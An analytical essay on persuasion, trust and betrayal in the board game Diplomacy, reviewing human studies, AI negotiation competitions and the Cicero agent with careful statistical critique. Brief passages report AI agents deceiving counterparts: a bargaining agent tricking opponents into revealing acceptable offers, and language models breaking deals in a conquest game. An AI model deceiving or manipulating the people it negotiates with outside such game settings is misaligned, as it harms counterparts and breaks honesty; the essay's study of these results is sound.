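A sceptic might say that people respond to the form of a reason and hardly notice its content. The best-known evidence is in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people at a library copying machine and asked to use it first, giving either no reason, an empty one ("because I have to make copies") or a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

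| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% agreed | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% agreed | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but had no effect for a large one. Langer and colleagues infer that people habitually grant requests that come with reasons, but start to think when granting a request would take some effort.

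Each group had only 15 people, so the rise from 60% to 93% amounts to five people. A statistical critique, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), puts the difference at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14, and criticises popular accounts that call "because" a magic word and omit the results for large favours. Folkes, in *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), failed to replicate the result in two studies at copying machines, although the requests were worded differently. Folkes also found that people agreed less often when the experimenter's stated reason was not wanting to wait than when it was feeling sick, so they must have paid some attention to the reason.

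Even if the original result is right, it is little help to Italy at Munich. France would be risking Marseilles, which makes this a large favour, and has up to 15 minutes to think about it. An empty reason is more likely to work when Italy asks for something that seems to cost France nothing, such as leaving a fleet where it is for another turn.

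## Friendliness, reassurance and apology

Even when Italy gives France a good reason to attack Munich, France has to wonder whether Italy will keep its promise. Players try to settle such doubts with friendly messages. These take little effort to write and contain little that the recipient can check, and they are at least as useful to an Italian player who is about to take Marseilles from France as to an honest ally.

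### What friendly messages do for an ally

Two neighbours who do not know each other have to guard their border. If friendly talk persuades each that the other is unlikely to attack, both can send units elsewhere. Li and colleagues cite research in which such rapport improved negotiations by increasing trust. Rapport also affects how players interpret ambiguous moves. An Italian army in Piedmont might be there to attack Marseilles or to help defend Venice, and a French player who likes Italy will probably accept the second explanation. Similarly, Aristotle says that a judge who feels friendly towards the accused sees little wrong in what they did.

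Compliments work through liking, one of Cialdini's principles. Praise for a particular move can also show that the speaker follows the board closely and might be a competent ally.

Reassurance addresses a player's fear of being stabbed. In the simplest version of the Munich example, France should accept Italy's offer only if it thinks Italy is more than 50% likely to be honest. If France's estimate is 40%, it keeps its army at home and both players lose a chance to weaken Germany. If a reassurance raised the estimate to 60%, France could accept the offer and move its army. Li and colleagues also count supportive remarks about the listener's position as reassurance, such as telling France that Marseilles looks safe.

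A player who apologises for breaking a promise accepts responsibility for it, whereas one who makes an excuse denies it. The apology at least confirms that the two players had an agreement and that both know what broke it, which may help the victim believe that both will understand the next agreement the same way. But it does not change what the stabber could gain from another stab. Handing back a captured centre would be more convincing, because the stabber gives something up and everyone can see it.

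Players seldom repair a broken alliance. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) studied 249 online games of Diplomacy and found that allies were about five times as likely to become enemies as enemies were to become allies. Two players who had fought for two seasons had a 7% chance of becoming allies, and after more than ten seasons the chance was 5%. These figures come from players' orders, so they don't show how many players apologised or whether apologising helped. In one experiment, apologies did influence language-model opponents.

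### Why an attacker writes the same messages

An attacker and an honest ally can want France to make the same move. If France's army leaves Marseilles for Munich, this weakens Germany, which helps an honest Italy, but it also leaves Marseilles empty for an Italy that plans to attack. Either way, Italy wants France to believe "I would never move on Marseilles", so the message fails Farrell and Rabin's self-signalling test, which requires that the speaker want the message believed only if it is true. A friendly attacker can also explain away a build-up on the border. After a first stab, an apology may give the attacker the turn it needs for a second, and the victim can fake forgiveness for the same purpose, as Yellow did in O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game.

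How much a reassurance should change France's mind depends on how often allies and attackers each send one. Suppose France initially thinks Italy is equally likely to be an ally or an attacker.

| Allies who send a reassurance | Attackers who send one | Chance that Italy is an ally if it sends one | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 95% | 49% | 67% |

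In the first case, the reassurance is some evidence that the sender is an ally, because some attackers don't bother to lie so directly or don't like to. But silence looks so suspicious that attackers have a strong reason to start sending reassurances too. Once they send them as often as allies do, France learns nothing from the message. If they send them more often than allies do, a reassurance becomes very slight evidence of an attack.

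### Alliances that ended in betrayal

Niculae and colleagues tested whether betrayers write differently from loyal allies. They identified alliances from the players' orders, counting support for another player's unit as a friendly act and invading that player's territory or supporting their enemy as a hostile one. An alliance had to span at least three seasons and include at least two consecutive friendly acts, with each player helping the other. It ended in betrayal if at least two hostile acts followed, and the betrayer was whoever committed the first.

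The researchers paired each betrayal with a lasting alliance of similar length from a similar stage of a game. They analysed only messages sent before the last friendly act, while the victim was still helping the betrayer. In one exchange, Germany offers to support Austria's armies if they move east. Austria replies, "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through", thanks Germany, and then invades it.

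Programs measured the share of sentences with positive wording, how polite each message was, and the use of words about future plans, such as "next" and "thereafter".

| Cue | Over the alliance as a whole | As the betrayal approached |
|---|---|---|
| Positive wording | Betrayers used more than players in lasting alliances (p = 0.001) | Betrayers used even more |
| Politeness | Victims were slightly less polite than betrayers (p = 0.09) | Betrayers became less polite and victims more polite |
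| Talk of future plans | Victims used more than betrayers (p = 0.03) | Victims used even more |

The betrayers' positive wording fits the last case in the earlier table, in which attackers overdo their friendliness. Niculae and colleagues speculate that betrayers were overcompensating for what they were about to do. But the matching did not account for the players' strength on the board, and a winning player may be both more cheerful and readier to stab. The programs also measured wording, not tactics, so the result does not show whether betrayers wrote more reassurances, compliments or just pleasant remarks.

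Politeness is harder to interpret because the pattern reversed. Niculae and colleagues suggest that a betrayer who planned the attack early may have used politeness to deceive. They also suggest that the victim's bluntness may have helped cause the betrayal, since a player who keeps receiving blunt requests may come to value the alliance less and leave it sooner.

### Whether a warning would come in time

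The researchers next trained a statistical model to predict which alliances would end in betrayal. They gave it 663 seasons from alliances that ended in betrayal and 712 from alliances that lasted. It was right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing "lasting".

Niculae and colleagues say the model did better than the players, but this comparison is unfair to the players. Every victim in the sample failed to see the betrayal coming, because a player who saw it would have stopped helping or attacked first. A player who attacked first would appear in the data as the betrayer.

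A player would also need to know when the attack was coming. For alliances that ended in betrayal after at least four seasons, a second model predicted which season came just before the last friendly act. Only 14% of seasons fitted that description. The model's F1 was 0.31, compared with 0.25 for a program that gave a warning every season, and the correlation between its predictions and the outcomes was 0.17. These two scores are consistent with 25 warnings per 100 seasons, of which 6 are right, or with 50 warnings, of which 10 are right, so only one warning in four or five is correct. Some of the false warnings were merely early, since 39% of them came within two seasons of the last friendly act.

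False alarms are a bigger obstacle than lack of time, at least online. A player who abandoned an ally at every warning would usually be abandoning someone who was still going to help. Online players do have time to react, because the cues appear before the last friendly act. The victim still has at least one set of orders to write before the attack, and an average season in these games lasted nine days. Players around a table have 15 minutes and no program to count their words.

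Players could still use the cues to take smaller precautions. If France notices that it has been doing all the planning, it can ask Italy to set out its orders for the next turn. This does little harm if Italy is loyal, and it gives France a specific promise to check. France can also leave one unit near Marseilles. Attackers could adapt too, by adding a few plans to their cheerful messages. Niculae and colleagues do not expect anyone to predict betrayal with high accuracy, because betrayal would be rare if players had a reliable way to avoid it.

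### Warm and dominant agents in one-off bargaining

The Diplomacy games show how betrayers write, but not whether friendliness helps negotiators. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in June 2026, studied this in a competition between AI agents. The 278 participants wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In the preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, a job contract and a rental contract. Every agent negotiated with every other agent in both roles, such as buyer and seller, for a total of 180,098 negotiations.

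In the two price tasks, whatever one side gained the other lost. The contract tasks covered several issues, so each side could concede the issues it cared about less. If the agents failed to agree, they got nothing in the price tasks and 500 points in the contract tasks.

Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness, sympathy and understanding of the other side's needs) and for dominance (assertiveness and pushing for one's own interests). An agent could score high on both, as "Therapist 2.0" presumably did. Its instructions, quoted in MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), include "You aren't a negotiator, you're a therapist", but also tell it to use what it learns to "get every drop of value" from the deal. The agent did well at reaching deals, gaining value and making a good impression.

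Warmer agents reached more deals in all four tasks, while dominance had no clear effect on the number of deals in any of them. The table shows the researchers' regression estimates of how much an agent's average result changed with 50 more points of warmth or dominance.

| Task | Average result | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
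|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | $37 | +$6 | −$6 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Chair | $28 | +$3 | No clear effect | +$3 | +$4 |
| Job contract | 1,634 points | +112 | −33 | No clear effect | +28 |
| Rental contract | 1,900 points | +226 | −90 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Warm agents usually got slightly worse terms when they reached a deal, but they earned more points overall because they reached more deals. In the rental task, 63% of negotiations ended in a deal, and a deal was worth about 2,700 points to each side on average. An agent that gave up 90 points per deal could therefore break even by raising its deal rate by less than three percentage points. The overall gain of 226 points implies that warmer agents' deal rate was more than ten percentage points higher.

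When the two sides reached a deal, warmth had no clear effect on their combined points, so it did not help them find better trades. Dominance got an agent better terms for itself in two of the four tasks. It also reduced the combined points in both contract tasks, but by well under 1%.

After each negotiation, the AI counterparts rated how fair and satisfying it had been and what they thought of the relationship. Warmer agents got better ratings in every task, almost entirely because they reached more deals. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, 50 more points of warmth raised the rating by 0.02 at most. Dominance lowered the rating slightly in the table task and had no clear effect in the others. The AI raters may have been poor judges of tone, since they gave nearly every completed deal about 5.7. But when a model rated transcripts from a separate study that included human negotiators,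 its ratings correlated with the people's own (0.58).

Accounts of the competition sometimes confuse dominance with coldness. Walsh writes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents were more likely to end up without a deal. This was true of "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed to use "ruthless tactics" and whose counterparts often walked away, but not of dominant agents in general.

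The participants wrote their own instructions, so those who made theirs warm may also have made them better in other ways. Many participants apparently did not expect warmth to help. After seeing how their agents did in the first round, they made the agents less warm and more dominant on average for the second. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the result might also reflect how readily that model responds to kindness. The competition provides no evidence about apologies, because the agents hardly ever made one.

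The bargaining tasks also differ from Diplomacy in ways that probably exaggerate the value of warmth. Each negotiation was between two agents with no memory of earlier meetings and no third party to side with. Deals were final, so nobody could agree to a rent and then refuse to pay it. In Diplomacy, reaching an agreement is often easier than getting the other side to keep it. The language models in O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game reached a deal in nearly every negotiation but often broke it. Being friendly to get more agreements helps much less if the other side doesn't keep them.

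Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may also matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other treats it badly. A Diplomacy power with two centres left has such poor alternatives, and may well accept help from a rude neighbour.

### Being liked and scoring well

Earlier competitions between agents and people suggested that agents had to choose between winning and being liked. *Results of the first annual Human-Agent League* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) found that some agents gained more points than their human opponents while others were more likeable.

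In the next year's competition, each person negotiated three times with the same agent, for seven minutes each time. Mell, Gratch and colleagues (2019), in *The Likeability-Success Tradeoff*, tested ten submitted agents and a baseline agent, each with about 25 people. People liked an agent less the larger its lead over them, and more when the two sides earned more points in total.

Part of this trade-off comes from how the researchers measured it. An agent's lead is its score minus the person's, so it can grow because the person did badly. One of the three questions about likeability asked how satisfied people were with the agreement, and someone who has just lost badly is unlikely to give a high rating. Mell and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether winning makes people dislike an agent or their dislike is merely a sign that it is winning.

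The trade-off also depended on the size of the joint gains. People disliked an agent that took most of the points when the two sides earned many between them, but a big lead did not make the agent less likeable when joint gains were small. The paper describes the relationship between lead and likeability at small joint gains as positive in one place and absent in another. Mell and colleagues suggest that when there is little to divide, people either don't notice they are losing or mind an unfair share less.

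Glinda concentrated on friendliness and was the most liked agent, with 17.7 points for likeability against an average of 14.4. Equalist used a quite different strategy and scored the most, with 89.7 points against an average of 77.0. It offered people a very good deal in the first negotiation, asked for a very good one in return in the second, and bargained hard in the third. Its average score rose from 24.5 in the first negotiation to 36.1 in the second. Mell and colleagues suspect that people understood they owed a favour but did not keep track of how large it was.

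Vaccaro and colleagues' result looks like the opposite of this trade-off because the two studies measured different things. Mell and colleagues asked whether people like an agent that beats them, and Vaccaro and colleagues asked whether an agent does better when instructed to be warm. Warmth helped mostly by preventing failed negotiations. Among completed deals, the warm agents in the 2026 study usually gained less too.

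Among their individual agents, the trade-off between gaining value and making a good impression ranged from severe to nearly absent. The agent that gained the most in the price tasks tricked its counterparts into revealing the offers they would accept, and their ratings placed it in the bottom 4%. The agent with the best combined results, which prepared thoroughly before each negotiation, did better than 93% of agents at gaining value for itself and 97% at making a good impression.

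Equalist's strategy is the closest of these to ordinary play in Diplomacy, where Italy might support France into Munich one year and ask for help against Austria the next. Equalist could safely turn tough in the third negotiation because it was the last, so its partners had no later chance to respond. To do the same with France, Italy would have to wait until France was too weak to retaliate or the game was nearly over.

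## Which modes go with trust and with winning in human games

In competitions between bargaining agents, designers set each agent's negotiating style, so researchers can measure how that style affects results. Nobody has assigned styles to human Diplomacy players, so researchers can only compare people who chose to be friendly, argumentative or open about their plans. Those players may have chosen their style because of how the game was going. Jaidka and colleagues and Li and colleagues both made such comparisons, but with different games, labels and measures of success.

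| | Jaidka and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Games | About a dozen, between recruited players | 4,000 from the website webDiplomacy |
| Labels | Five, from trained classifiers | Eight, from a language model |
| Short-term outcome | Whether the recipient believed a message | Supply centres gained or lost in a year |
| Long-term outcome | Who had the higher score when a conversation ended | Who won the game |

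### Plans, friendliness and disbelief

Jaidka and colleagues fitted a linear mixed model to the recipients' own marks of whether each message was true or false. This regression estimates how each label changes the chance that the recipient believes the message, while allowing for differences between games and for how long the two players had been talking. Two labels lowered that chance: friendliness and the speaker's move (plan disclosure), in which a player announces its own orders.

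The effect cannot have been large in absolute terms, because recipients disbelieved only 4.3% of messages. Even if stating a plan had doubled that rate, recipients would still have believed more than 91% of the messages that stated one.

Jaidka and colleagues did not expect this result. They suggested afterward that friendliness and information about oneself are the least useful things a speaker can give in a social exchange. That might explain why France would not value a compliment, but not why France would think it false. The explanation also doesn't fit plan disclosure well, since Italy can hardly tell France anything more useful than where the Italian armies are going.

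A simpler explanation is that plan disclosure may look less trustworthy than other talk about moves only because it makes a claim the recipient can doubt. A player can lie by saying "I'm moving to Tyrolia" but not by asking "Are you moving to Tyrolia?", and the label for the recipient's move includes many questions and proposals.

Friendliness may also be a response to suspicion. Italy has the most reason to write "I would never move on Marseilles" when France is already worried about Marseilles. If France then marks the message as false, the reassurance did not necessarily cause the doubt. The model controlled for the length of a conversation, but not for how well the two players were getting on.

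The evidence from wording is mixed. Jaidka and colleagues also trained models to predict belief directly from the text. In the simpler models, words such as "friend" and "buddy" counted towards belief, although the friendliness label counted against it in the regression. "I" and "my" counted against belief in the simpler models but towards it in the neural networks.

The regression provides little evidence about reasons because the labels for reasoning were so unreliable. Believing a message is also different from trusting its sender. France might believe everything Italy writes about this turn and still keep an army in Marseilles because of what Italy might do next year.

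### Predicting a rare event

Jaidka and colleagues next tested whether the labels could predict which messages a recipient would disbelieve. They gave a small language model different combinations of the three modes.

| Modes given to the model | Accuracy | F1 on disbelieved messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.842 | 0.062 |
| Pathos | 0.939 | 0.040 |
| Logos | 0.939 | 0.031 |
| Ethos | 0.944 | 0.028 |
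| Pathos and logos | 0.937 | 0.045 |
| Pathos and ethos | 0.941 | 0.046 |
| Logos and ethos | 0.943 | 0.038 |
| All three | 0.942 | 0.072 |

An accuracy of 94.4% is lower than the roughly 95.7% that a program would get on the whole collection by always answering "believed". The test messages seem to have included a slightly higher share of disbelieved ones, since models in the appendix that caught none of them scored 94.8% or 94.9%. The best model in the table scored lower than those models.

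The F1 scores are no better. All of those in the table are lower than a coin toss would get. If 51 of 1,000 messages are disbelieved, tossing a coin for each message would flag about 500 and catch about half of the 51, for an F1 of about 0.09. A plain logistic regression in the appendix reached 0.114.

The labels may contain some information despite the low F1. The appendix gives a precision of 0.111 and a recall of 0.056 for the model with all three modes. In those 1,000 messages, it would flag about 26, about 3 of them correctly, which is roughly twice as many as 26 random flags would catch. It would miss the other 48 messages that arouse suspicion, so a player could not use it to decide which messages will do so.

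The table doesn't support Jaidka and colleagues' conclusion that ethos contributes most. Ethos has the lowest F1 of the three modes when used alone. Removing it from the full model lowers F1 by 0.027, while removing pathos lowers it by 0.034. With so few disbelieved messages, none of these differences is large enough to rank the modes.

### Learning a reward from finished conversations

To study winning, Jaidka and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates what reward would account for recorded behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies the reward and an agent learns how to earn it. Most versions of inverse reinforcement learning need recordings of experts, but using only the top three players in each Diplomacy game as experts would mean throwing away almost half the data.

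*Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (El Asri, Geist and colleagues, 2016) presents a version of inverse reinforcement learning that can learn from both good and bad behaviour. Its applications include spoken dialogue systems, whose owners often have many recordings of varying quality. A human expert scores each recording as a whole, and the method infers how much each moment contributed to that score.

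The method describes each moment, or state *s*, by a list of numbers φ(*s*), such as a player's lead in the game. The reward for a state is a weighted sum of these numbers:

*r*(*s*) = θ · φ(*s*)

The weights θ are unknown. To find them, the method adds up the numbers over a recording and gives later states less weight through a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

μ = φ(*s*₀) + γφ(*s*₁) + γ²φ(*s*₂) + …

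The predicted score of the recording is θ · μ. For *n* recordings with actual scores *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, the method chooses the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible:

minimise (1/*n*) × Σ (*f*ᵢ − θ · μᵢ)²

This is ordinary linear regression, with one total for each feature of a recording. Suppose France and Italy exchange three messages, and the features are France's lead over Italy and its importance in the network of messages. Across the three messages, France's lead is 0, 1 and 1, and its importance is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total for the lead is 0 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, and the total for importance is 0.2 + 0.27 + 0.324 = 0.79. With weights of 1 and 2, the predicted score is about 3.3. If France finished on 5, the regression would adjust the weights to reduce that error without creating larger ones in other conversations.

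In the Diplomacy version, a recording is one player's side of a conversation with another, and that player's final score replaces the expert's rating. This changes what the method learns, because an expert could judge how well France handled Italy, while France's score also depends on what happened elsewhere. If Russia collapses while France and Italy are talking, France may finish with more centres even if it negotiated badly.

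El Asri and colleagues also assume that the recordings are independent, but conversations in Diplomacy are not. France may be talking to six other players, and its score rises or falls in all six conversations at once. In an earlier report on the same project, *Using Graph-Aware Reinforcement Learning to Identify Winning Strategies in Diplomacy Games*, Ahuja, Ng and Jaidka (2021) counted 241 conversations from only 12 games.

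### How much of the prediction is rhetoric

The "winner" in this test is the player with the higher score at the end of a conversation, not necessarily the player who wins the game. A prediction counts as correct if that player also had the higher average reward during the conversation. Since there are two players, random guessing would be right half the time.

| What the model knows at each message | Accuracy | Reported by |
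|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two scores | 0.71 | Ahuja and colleagues |
| Position in the message network | 0.64 | Jaidka and colleagues |
| Both | 0.79 | Both |

When the difference in scores is the model's only input, the model has almost nothing to learn. The reward is the lead multiplied by a single weight, so if the weight is positive, the player with the higher average reward is the one who was ahead on average. The 0.71 then means that the player who led on average also finished ahead in 71% of conversations. When Ahuja and colleagues examined individual cases, they likewise found that the model predicted correctly when an early lead lasted and wrongly when the other player overturned it.

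A player's position in the message network doesn't measure rhetoric either. Jaidka and colleagues linked players who exchanged messages, gave more weight to links between those who wrote often, and calculated eight measures of each player's importance. One of them, betweenness, is high for a player who lies on the shortest paths between others, as France would if Italy and England both wrote to France but not to each other. Such a player can control who learns what. But the measures depend only on who wrote to whom and how often, so a player who threatened everyone could have the same scores as one who flattered everyone.

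It is unclear whether the strategy labels were used in the prediction. When describing their method, Jaidka and colleagues write that the plain model uses the players' scores, but when describing the experiment, they write that it relies solely on negotiation strategies. They rank the network-only model second, so the plain model must have scored below 0.64, whichever it used. If it used strategies, strategies alone predicted less well than network position did. If it used scores, the result conflicts with the earlier figure of 0.71.

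Game scores probably account for the rise from 0.64 to 0.79, which Jaidka and colleagues attribute to social influence. The 0.64 model already included social influence, and the earlier report describes its own 0.79 model as a combination of network position and game scores. If so, network position adds 8 percentage points to a prediction based on scores, and scores add 15 to a prediction based on network position.

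Those 8 points still suggest that a well-connected player does better than the score alone would predict. The combined model also did better than the others when it could use only each player's first six messages, so it didn't depend entirely on late information. But two players may begin talking when one is already well ahead, and people have good reason to write to whoever looks strong. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can replay a conversation to see what would have happened if a player had written something else.

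### The webDiplomacy games

Li and colleagues had far more data. The administrator of webDiplomacy licensed them 4,000 games with every message, order and board position. The administrator sampled these from games that had private messages, more than three strong players and no failures to submit orders. Strong players were those who had joined more than five games, won more than one, won more than 5% of those they played, and met minimum standards for rating, points and reliability.

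The collection therefore represents committed players who faced fairly strong opponents. It includes few beginners' games and few games in which a losing player stopped submitting orders. Flattery might work better on the excluded players, and those who remain probably wrote more from hopeless positions than most people do.

Qwen3 labelled every message for the eight tactics. Li and colleagues then totalled each player's use of each tactic over a game year and compared it with the number of supply centres the player gained or lost that year.

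| Mode | Tactic | Correlation with yearly gain | Coefficient in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethos | Game-Move | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Ethos | Share-Information | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Logos | Reasoning | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Pathos | Rapport | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Pathos | Apologies | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Pathos | Compliment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Pathos | Personal-Thoughts | 0.13 | −0.05 |
| Pathos | Reassurance | 0.15 | −0.25 |

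Players who used more of any tactic tended to gain more centres, and each correlation is statistically significant (p < 0.000001). With so many games, even a weak correlation can reach this level of significance, and one of 0.13 would do so with about 1,500 observations. The correlations are modest, with talk about moves accounting for less than 6% of the variation in yearly gains and personal thoughts for less than 2%.

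All eight correlations are positive partly because people who write more use more of every tactic. The regression in the last column controls for this by including the number of sentences and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) along with all eight tactics. Each coefficient therefore compares players who wrote about the same amount and used the other tactics equally often. Rapport and talk about moves stay clearly positive. Reasoning, reassurance and shared information turn negative, and personal thoughts turn slightly negative. Apologies and compliments make no measurable difference.

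### Reading the regression

In the appendix, Li and colleagues conclude that logos and ethos are the most effective strategies and that players were sceptical of pathos. Their own table contradicts this. Reasoning, the only logos tactic, has a negative coefficient. Rapport, a pathos tactic, has the second-highest coefficient, which is strongly positive in both the table (0.405) and the text (0.51). Ethos has one positive tactic and one negative one. The results therefore don't favour any of Aristotle's modes as a whole, and counting tactics by mode would hide most of what the regression found.

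The negative coefficient for reassurance (−0.25) mainly compares it with other ways to build rapport, such as joking or talking about "you and me", because most reassuring messages should also count as rapport. It doesn't show that France would lose centres by reassuring Italy instead of writing nothing.

Reasoning overlaps with talk about moves in a similar way, so its coefficient of −0.18 roughly compares proposals with reasons to proposals without them. Old allies can write "Burgundy to Munich, with your support?" without giving a reason. A player who has to explain at length why the attack is a good idea is probably dealing with someone reluctant. Reasons may therefore go with smaller gains because players give them in harder negotiations.

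The regression also allowed the effect of a tactic to vary with how much a player wrote. For players who wrote a lot, talk about moves went with smaller additional gains, and sharing information was less of a disadvantage. Perhaps a report about England is more useful in a long exchange, where the recipient can ask how the speaker knows, but the regression can't test that.

Li and colleagues attribute the strength of Game-Move to costly signalling, the idea that people believe signals that are hard to fake. They argue that specific tactical information takes analysis to produce and exposes the speaker to risk. Some plans do carry that risk, but Game-Move also covers questions and requests, which reveal much less, and an invented plan is easy to write.

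### Predicting gains from talk alone

Li and colleagues also trained three kinds of model to predict a player's gains from the labels. All three were right about 61% of the time. They compare this with 50% for always giving the more common answer, but the reported precision and recall imply that players gained in about 46% of cases. Always answering "no gain" would have been right about 54% of the time, so the labels improved the prediction by about 7 percentage points, not 11.

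The area under the ROC curve was about 0.65, which means that, given a random case with a gain and a random case without one, the model would rate the first as more likely to be a gain about 65% of the time. So the amount and kind of talk carry some information about who is doing well. But the models did not receive the board position, so these results don't show whether an observer who could see the map would learn anything more from the talk.

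The gradient boosting model also ranked the features by how much it relied on them. Game-Move came first with 18.7%, then rapport with 11.6% and reassurance with 5.6%. This ranking doesn't show whether a feature helped players, because a feature can be useful for predicting losses as well as gains. Li and colleagues take the results for rapport and reassurance as evidence that well-timed social cues help, but reassurance had a negative coefficient in their regression.

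### Winners and losers with equally many centres

To study long-term success, Li and colleagues compared each game's winner with one randomly chosen loser. They counted how many tactics each used per year, and compared the two when they held the same number of supply centres. Otherwise, any difference would mostly have come from large powers having more to discuss.

| Supply centres held | Tactics per year, eventual winners | Tactics per year, losers | Significant after correction |
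|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.25 | 8.56 | No |
| 4 | 17.14 | 12.17 | Yes |
| 5 | 19.95 | 12.54 | Yes |
| 6 | 17.86 | 11.16 | Yes |
| 8 | 13.13 | 9.19 | Yes |
| 10 | 12.76 | 6.92 | No |

At five centres, eventual winners used about 60% more tactics than losers, a standardised difference of 0.41. If the counts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen winner would have used more than a randomly chosen loser about 61% of the time. Winners also used more at every higher centre count tested, but the differences from nine centres up were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Li and colleagues write that winners used more tactics in every phase of the game, but at three centres the losers used more. That difference could easily be chance, because few future winners seem to have spent long at three centres.

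These counts combine all eight tactics, so they can't show whether winners relied on ethos, logos or pathos. They may not show that winners were more persuasive either, because someone who sends twice as many messages will normally use about twice as many tactics. The paper's caption labels the figures "message frequency".

Two players with the same number of centres can have different prospects. One player with five centres may have just grown from three, with two new units to place and neighbours who want an alliance. Another may have fallen from eight and be losing a centre a year. The first is more likely to win and has more to write about.

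### When success produces the talk

The rules of the game alone create a link between talk and gains. France and Italy have to agree on exact orders for a joint attack, so messages about moves come before a successful one, no matter who suggested it or what convinced Italy. If Italy had already decided to attack Germany, the messages helped organise the attack but did not persuade anyone.

Suppose a player has a firm ally in 100 cases and no ally in another 100. Players with allies talk more and gain more, but the amount of talk has no effect on gains within either group. Talk and gains would still be correlated across all 200 cases, which could misleadingly suggest that talking more increases gains.

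| | Talk a lot | Talk little | Share who gain a centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players with an ally | 80 | 20 | 60% |
| Players without an ally | 20 | 80 | 30% |

Of the 100 players who talk a lot, 54 gain a centre (48 with an ally and 6 without). Of the 100 who talk little, 36 gain one (12 with an ally and 24 without). The correlation between talking and gaining is 0.18, in the middle of the range that Li and colleagues found, even though talking has no effect on gains in this example. The regression's controls for volume and other tactics would not necessarily solve the problem, because allies may also talk differently from strangers. Allies have more moves to coordinate, share more jokes, and have less need for reassurance or long explanations. These differences would produce much the same pattern of positive and negative coefficients.

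The stage of the game could have a similar effect. Most powers grow in the first year or two, when they take the unowned centres. All seven players are still in the game then and looking for allies, so they probably send the most messages in those years too. The variables listed in the regression do not include the year, the board position or the number of allies.

Timing is a particular problem for apologies because Li and colleagues matched each year's messages with the change in centres over the same year. If France breaks an agreement in spring by moving into Piedmont, apologises in summer and takes an Italian centre in autumn, the data contain an apology and a gain, but the broken agreement could have caused both.

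Skill could also raise both talk and gains, since good players may plan better and write their messages more carefully. Players can also win by planning well even if their messages are poor. In the games that *More Victories, Less Cooperation* analysed, copies of Cicero held more than half the seats and won 20 of 24 games, although the USC Information Sciences Institute reports that Cicero's messages often lacked coherence.

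More talk does not always go with winning. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes AI agents playing Among Us, a game in which a crew tries to identify hidden impostors. How much the agents talked had limited influence on which side won, and the numbers of crew members and impostors mattered much more. The agents talked at a fairly steady rate throughout, so if people in Diplomacy talk more when things are going well, that could partly explain the different results.

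### Less belief but larger gains

The two Diplomacy studies label messages differently, so their results may not conflict. Plan disclosure and friendliness went with disbelief in one, while talk about moves (Game-Move) and rapport went with gains in the other. Plan disclosure covers only the speaker's own moves, whereas Game-Move also includes requests, proposals and questions. Friendliness combines reassurance with other kinds of warmth, which had quite different coefficients when Li and colleagues separated them.

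Trust and winning are also different outcomes. France might doubt an unusually large share of Italy's announcements, perhaps one in ten, and still join enough of Italy's attacks for both to gain territory. A player who makes many proposals gives others more to doubt but also more chances to cooperate.

Both studies fit the idea that players reassure each other when relations are bad. Recipients were more likely to doubt friendly messages, and players who gave more reassurance gained less than players who otherwise wrote alike. A researcher could test this idea by following a pair of players from turn to turn and checking whether reassurance comes before or after a threatening move. The webDiplomacy records contain the dated messages and orders this requires. A researcher could also use them to compare what one player writes to two neighbours in the same turn, which would hold constant the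 player's skill, the year and the number of centres.

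## How AI players persuade compared with people

Researchers can read what human players write and order, but not what they are planning. An AI player can log its plans too, so researchers can check whether a message changed a player's mind. The best-studied case is Cicero, the Diplomacy agent that Meta announced in 2022. Cicero usually beat people, but its suggestions changed their orders only about half as often as other people's suggestions did. Li and colleagues found that ordinary language models differ from people in style, and that training the models on human messages reduced the differences only slightly.

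### How Cicero matched its messages to its plans

Cicero combines a planning program that chooses moves with a language model that writes messages to fit them. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022) took a language model with 2.7 billion parameters and trained it further on messages from webDiplomacy. About 40,000 of the site's games included messages between players, 12.9 million in all.

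A model that only imitated its training messages would not have based what it wrote on a plan. The researchers therefore used another model to label every training message with an "intent", the orders that its sender and recipient would most likely give if the conversation stopped there. They trained this second model only on cases in which players seemed to be honest about their moves, since a liar's orders do not match the message. Cicero's language model then learned from the labelled messages which words go with which plans.

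During a game, the planning program supplied the intent. In one position where Cicero was playing England and the plan was to take Belgium with French help, it wrote to France, "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" When the plan was to help France take Belgium, it offered support.

To choose moves, Cicero first predicted what everyone else would do. It assumed that players want good results but also tend to play as people usually do in the same position and after the same conversation. In each round of the calculation, the probability of a set of orders *a* is proportional to:

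τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*) ÷ λ)

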